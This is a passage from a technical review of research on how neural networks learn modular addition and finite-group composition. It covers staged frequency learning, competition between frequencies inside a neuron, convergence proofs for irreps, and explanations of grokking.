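| Frequency | Strength | Loss before | Loss after | Estimated time of the drop |
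|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.56 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.56 | 0.31 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0 | 64 |

The times are measured from the start of training, in multiples of the first one. They are lower limits because they assume that every neuron starts at the same size and turns to its best direction at once. In a run with 18 neurons, the network learned the frequencies in this order, and a numerical simulation of the two-step process closely matched gradient descent. Eighteen neurons are just enough to give each frequency six, the number that can cancel all the unwanted terms.

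The optimal network for this task has all three frequencies, and training reaches it. But a run that stops on the first plateau has only one frequency, although its loss has fallen by 76%.

With one-hot inputs, all the frequencies have the same strength, so this theory predicts no order among them. Kunin and colleagues' proof that the two-step process matches gradient flow covers only diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input by the product of its own two weights, and holds only as the initial weights shrink to zero. For modular addition, they also assume that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once. They acknowledge that many real loss curves have no visible steps, though such a curve could be the sum of many small steps.

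### Staged learning in linear attention

A network can also learn in-context regression in stages. Kunin and colleagues recover a result that Yedi Zhang and colleagues published in 2025 for a layer of linear attention with several heads. Each head has a key vector, a query vector and a value weight, so it has degree 3, like a squared neuron. A dormant head has the highest utility when its key and query both point in the direction of greatest input variance that no active head covers yet.

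Suppose the inputs have variances 4 and 1 in two directions and each prompt has 10 examples. The loss, again half the squared error, starts at 2.5. It falls to 0.87 when a head covers the first direction and to 0.55 when another covers the second. The waiting time for a direction is inversely proportional to the square of its variance, so the second direction takes about 16 times as long as the first from the same starting size.

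After the last stage of training, the step sizes are exactly those that Ahn and colleagues derived for the optimal layer. On the plateau before that stage, the layer takes a gradient step in one direction and ignores the other. An experimenter who examined the weights then would conclude that the derivation had failed, although it correctly describes the weights at the end of training.

### Sequences of group elements

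Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended the analysis to products of k elements of any finite group. The network has one hidden layer, whose neurons apply a polynomial of degree k. It learns one irrep at a time, or a pair if the irrep is complex, starting with the one for which

strength^(k+1) / (c · d)^((k−1)/2)

is largest. Here d is the irrep's dimension and c is 1 for a real irrep and 2 otherwise. The strength is the greatest factor by which the irrep's part of the input code, which is a matrix, can stretch a vector.

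For sums of two numbers, this gives the cube of the strength, as before. For sums of five, the exponent is 6, so doubling a frequency's strength multiplies its utility by 64 instead of 8. Longer sequences therefore separate the stages more.

With one-hot inputs, the strengths are equal and only the dimension matters. For products of two elements of S₅, the six-dimensional irrep has 41% of the utility of the sign irrep, and for products of five it has less than 3%. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers had trouble detecting a preference for low-dimensional irreps because they studied products of two. The margin derivation for two elements contains the same dimension-dependent factor, but its certificate cancels the factor by reweighting the wrong answers. Nothing cancels the factor early in training, so it affects the order in which the irreps appear.

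The number of neurons grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For sums of k numbers modulo an odd p, a sufficient width is

(k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · (p − 1)/2

For p = 113, the formula gives 336 neurons for two numbers, 5,376 for five and 315,392 for ten. The construction of Li and colleagues would need 28,672 for five, so this one needs fewer neurons, but Marchetti and colleagues prove that the exponential factor is unavoidable in general. They also trained 2,205 networks, varying the width, the size of the cyclic group and the length of the sequence. The width needed for a nearly perfect fit grew about as the formula predicts. Some narrower networks still did well with partial solutions, though their training was often unstable.

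Deeper networks can avoid the exponential growth because a product of many elements can be split into products of two. A recurrent network, which reads one element at a time, can multiply each new element into a running product, so its width doesn't depend on k. A network with several layers can multiply neighbours in pairs, so eight elements take three layers. Marchetti and colleagues construct weights for both but don't prove that training finds them. They also trained a recurrent network, and the matrix that carries information from step to step came close to the predicted form, with a separate block for each irrep.

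### Competition between frequencies in one neuron

With one-hot inputs, all frequencies are equally strong, yet each neuron still ends up with a single frequency. He and colleagues, who reverse engineered the ReLU network for p = 23, explain this by a competition between frequencies inside each neuron.

They start from the fact that while the outputs are tiny, the network assigns every answer a probability of about 1/p. Lowering the cross-entropy loss is then nearly the same as raising the average margin, with all wrong answers weighted equally. Morwani and colleagues maximized this quantity in the single-neuron step of their certificate. So a calculation meant for the end of training also describes the beginning, where it requires small initial weights but no L2,3 penalty. This probably helps explain why single-frequency neurons appear so reliably in networks that violate the theorem's other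 conditions, and why they appear long before the margin is close to its maximum.

A random neuron begins as a mixture of all the frequencies. As long as the outputs stay small, each frequency in each neuron evolves independently of the others. A frequency whose phases already obey the phase rule grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, so small initial differences in size become large. If one such frequency starts 25% larger than another, it is 3.5 times as large by the time it has grown tenfold, and 26 times as large by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

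The initial phases also affect which frequency comes to dominate a neuron. In this network the phase rule requires the output phase to be twice the input phase. The cosine of a frequency's deviation from this rule multiplies its growth rate, so a frequency that is more than 90 degrees off shrinks at first. Training also reduces the deviation. By the formula of He and colleagues, a deviation of 90 degrees falls to about half a degree before the output wave has grown fourfold. If all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest deviation comes to dominate with high probability. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the initial weights determine the dominant frequency.

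Likewise, in the example with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, frequency 1 has a growth constant eight times that of frequency 3, so frequency 3 can still come to dominate a neuron where it starts more than eight times as large. A neuron concentrated on a weaker frequency stays there, because moving a small share s of its squared size to a stronger frequency lowers the utility by an amount proportional to s and raises it only by an amount proportional to s^(3/2). Kunin and colleagues therefore seem to be mistaken in stating that the utility has no local maxima except at the strongest frequency. The order of the loss drops doesn't depend on whether they are, because neurons at the strongest frequency still grow fastest.

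He and colleagues proved their results for squared neurons but found that these often train badly. The few neurons whose phases start out best aligned grow so fast that they dominate the output, and the others never develop. ReLU neurons don't have this problem, but they don't keep to a single frequency. When He and colleagues started them with one frequency, small amounts of its multiples appeared. The gradient towards r times the main frequency is weaker by a factor of about r². In the input weights, the largest additions were at three and five times the main frequency, as one would expect from the shapes Swaroop found, which lie between a cosine and a square wave.

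### A convergence proof for finite groups

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same research team, extends the analysis from addition to any finite group. In its model, each squared neuron has two input lists, one output list and a separate scale. Training first changes the direction of the lists, keeping their length constant and the scales fixed at a small value. It then holds the lists fixed while the scales grow.

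For the first stage, they proved that a neuron with random initial lists converges with probability one to a single nontrivial irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if different). For a d-dimensional irrep, the neuron's coefficients form a d×d matrix for each list, and these matrices converge to rank one. Each matrix is then the product of one column and one row, so about 2d numbers determine it instead of d². The output matrix is proportional to the product of the two input matrices.

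For real irreps, maximizing the average margin gives this same form, because training again increases the average margin. The proof also shows that training from a random start doesn't get stuck elsewhere. At some of the other points where the gradient is zero, the neuron mixes several irreps or has a matrix of higher rank. These points are saddles with at least one uphill direction, and random starts avoid them with probability one. The neuron can reach the remaining points only if its three lists start with exactly equal amounts of each irrep, which has probability zero.

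The theorem assumes that the network trains on every pair of elements, and it holds exactly only for an approximate loss that keeps the leading terms for small outputs. Over any fixed training time, true gradient flow stays arbitrarily close to the approximate version if the scale is small enough. But the bound on the difference grows exponentially with time, while the theorem concerns the limit of infinite time. Fixing the lengths also removes the uneven growth that makes ordinary squared networks unstable.

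The proof doesn't determine which irrep a neuron ends up using. In experiments on S₄, He and colleagues found that most neurons ended up using large irreps, even though small ones allow a higher average margin. They attribute this to the random initial weights. An irrep of dimension d accounts for d² of the 24 independent weight lists, so a three-dimensional irrep starts with, on average, nine times as much of the neuron's squared size as a one-dimensional one.

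This is compatible with the prediction by Marchetti and colleagues that small irreps come first. They describe which neurons become active first when the neurons' sizes can change, whereas He and colleagues count how many neurons learn each irrep when those sizes are fixed. Small irreps could appear first and still end up with fewer neurons. A complete network needs more neurons for the larger irreps in any case.

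In the second stage, the loss falls to zero if the frozen lists already give the correct answer the highest score on every question. He and colleagues proved that the lists do this for wide networks on commutative groups whose nontrivial irreps are all complex, such as addition modulo an odd number, but only when the two inputs share one list. They confirmed it by experiment for a non-commutative group of 21 elements.

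The false peaks remain with shared lists. When He and colleagues trained 1,024 neurons with separate lists on a cyclic group of 15 elements, the frequencies were evenly spread and the two input phases were independent. They expect false peaks here as well, but independent phases make every unwanted term average to zero. For a prime p, a very wide network with these properties and equal scales would satisfy all the conditions of the maximum-margin theorem. So training appears to reach the optimum itself in this idealized setting, not just the right kind of neuron.

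### Starting from the data

Both of these analyses write the weights in terms of waves or irreps from the beginning, which arguably presupposes part of the answer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the waves from the training data. For each first number x, it uses a table of how often each second number y occurs with each label z. In modular addition, the table for x = 2 pairs 0 with 2, 1 with 3, and so on, so it is a matrix that shifts a list by two places.

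While the weights are small, these tables determine the leading part of the gradient. Shifting by two places and then by three gives the same result as shifting by three and then by two, so the shift matrices commute. They therefore share a set of eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that each matrix only multiplies by a number. For shifts, these eigenvectors are the complex waves of the discrete Fourier transform. The equations separate into one set per frequency when they are written in terms of these waves.

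The equations include weight decay, which acts as a filter. If a frequency has the same size s in all three weight lists and its phases are aligned, then

ds/dt = C · s² − λs

where C is a constant and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The frequency grows only if it starts above λ/C, and otherwise dies out. In experiments with p = 113 and random labels on a tenth of the training pairs, most neurons did shrink towards zero, and those that grew were close to single waves. With no weight decay, the network memorized everything and got none of the held-out sums right. With a moderate amount it learned addition and ignored the wrong labels, and with twice as much it learned nothing.

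In a stricter, neuron-by-neuron test, the researchers trained 50 neurons on addition modulo 7, using a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, and solved the simplified equations from the same initial weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations correctly predicted it for 93% of those. Solving for the optimum could not have predicted these frequencies, because every frequency is equally good for a single neuron.

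The derivation also implies that the activation function needs a squared term, because the linear terms cancel when every label is equally common. Networks with a linear or tanh activation, which have no such term, generalized poorly, while those with a squared or ReLU activation generalized well.

The researchers then applied the method to XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, which compares two numbers bit by bit. The tables gave a basis of lists whose entries are all +1 or −1, up to scale, and neurons close to single members of this basis appeared during training. The group version of the margin theorem already predicts these neurons, because XOR is a group operation whose irreps are exactly these lists. An operation that doesn't form a group would be a better test, but its tables might not share a basis. The researchers also acknowledge that their approximation may not hold for the whole of training.

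### From an early solution to a later one

Most of these theories assume training on every possible question, so they can't address grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy on unseen examples. The delay matters because a network may answer all its training questions correctly well before it contains the predicted algorithm.

Mohamadi and colleagues explain the delay as a move between two solutions. Early in training, a wide network's weights change so little that it behaves like a kernel method, which predicts by comparing each new input with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity. Such a method can fit the training set, but nothing in the network's initial state distinguishes one number from another, so addition is exactly as hard for it as any version of the task with the numbers relabelled at random. For the regression version, where the network scores triples (a, b, c),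 they proved that such a kernel method has at least half the error of always predicting 0 unless it is trained on a fixed fraction of all p³ triples. A network that fits the data with small weights needs only slightly more than p² triples, a share that shrinks roughly like 1/p.

Experiments on the ordinary classification task supported this account. The similarity measure hardly changed until the network had fitted the training set, then changed drastically. Smaller initial weights shortened the delay, and when they were small enough, accuracy on training and held-out pairs rose together. Mohamadi and colleagues build on a 2023 paper in which Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues proved that training can have one implicit bias early on and another later, such as a preference for large margins, and that this can cause grokking.

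He and colleagues found a different early solution in their ReLU network, which they trained on three quarters of the pairs modulo 23. When the network had memorized the training set, its neurons already had a dominant frequency, mixed with smaller amounts of others. It got about 70% of the held-out pairs right, but only because the two inputs share a weight list, so training on (a, b) also trains the network on (b, a). It failed on pairs that were missing from the training set in both orders. Weight decay then removed the extra frequencies, and accuracy rose towards 100%. The early solution was therefore a noisy version of the later one rather than a kernel method. The two studies used different activations and optimizers, so each description may be right for its own network.

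### Networks with more layers

None of these theories explains why transformers and other networks with a trainable embedding learn only a handful of frequencies. One reason may be that the embedding makes the neurons depend on one another. Each neuron can develop its own frequency independently when the inputs are one-hot, but neurons that receive an embedding can use only the frequencies it contains. The first few frequencies to grow in the embedding may therefore get a head start in every neuron. Under cross-entropy, those few can make the loss so small that little error remains for the others to correct. Testing this conjecture would require a theory of staged learning for more than one hidden layer, which Kunin and colleagues and Marchetti and colleagues both leave as an open problem.
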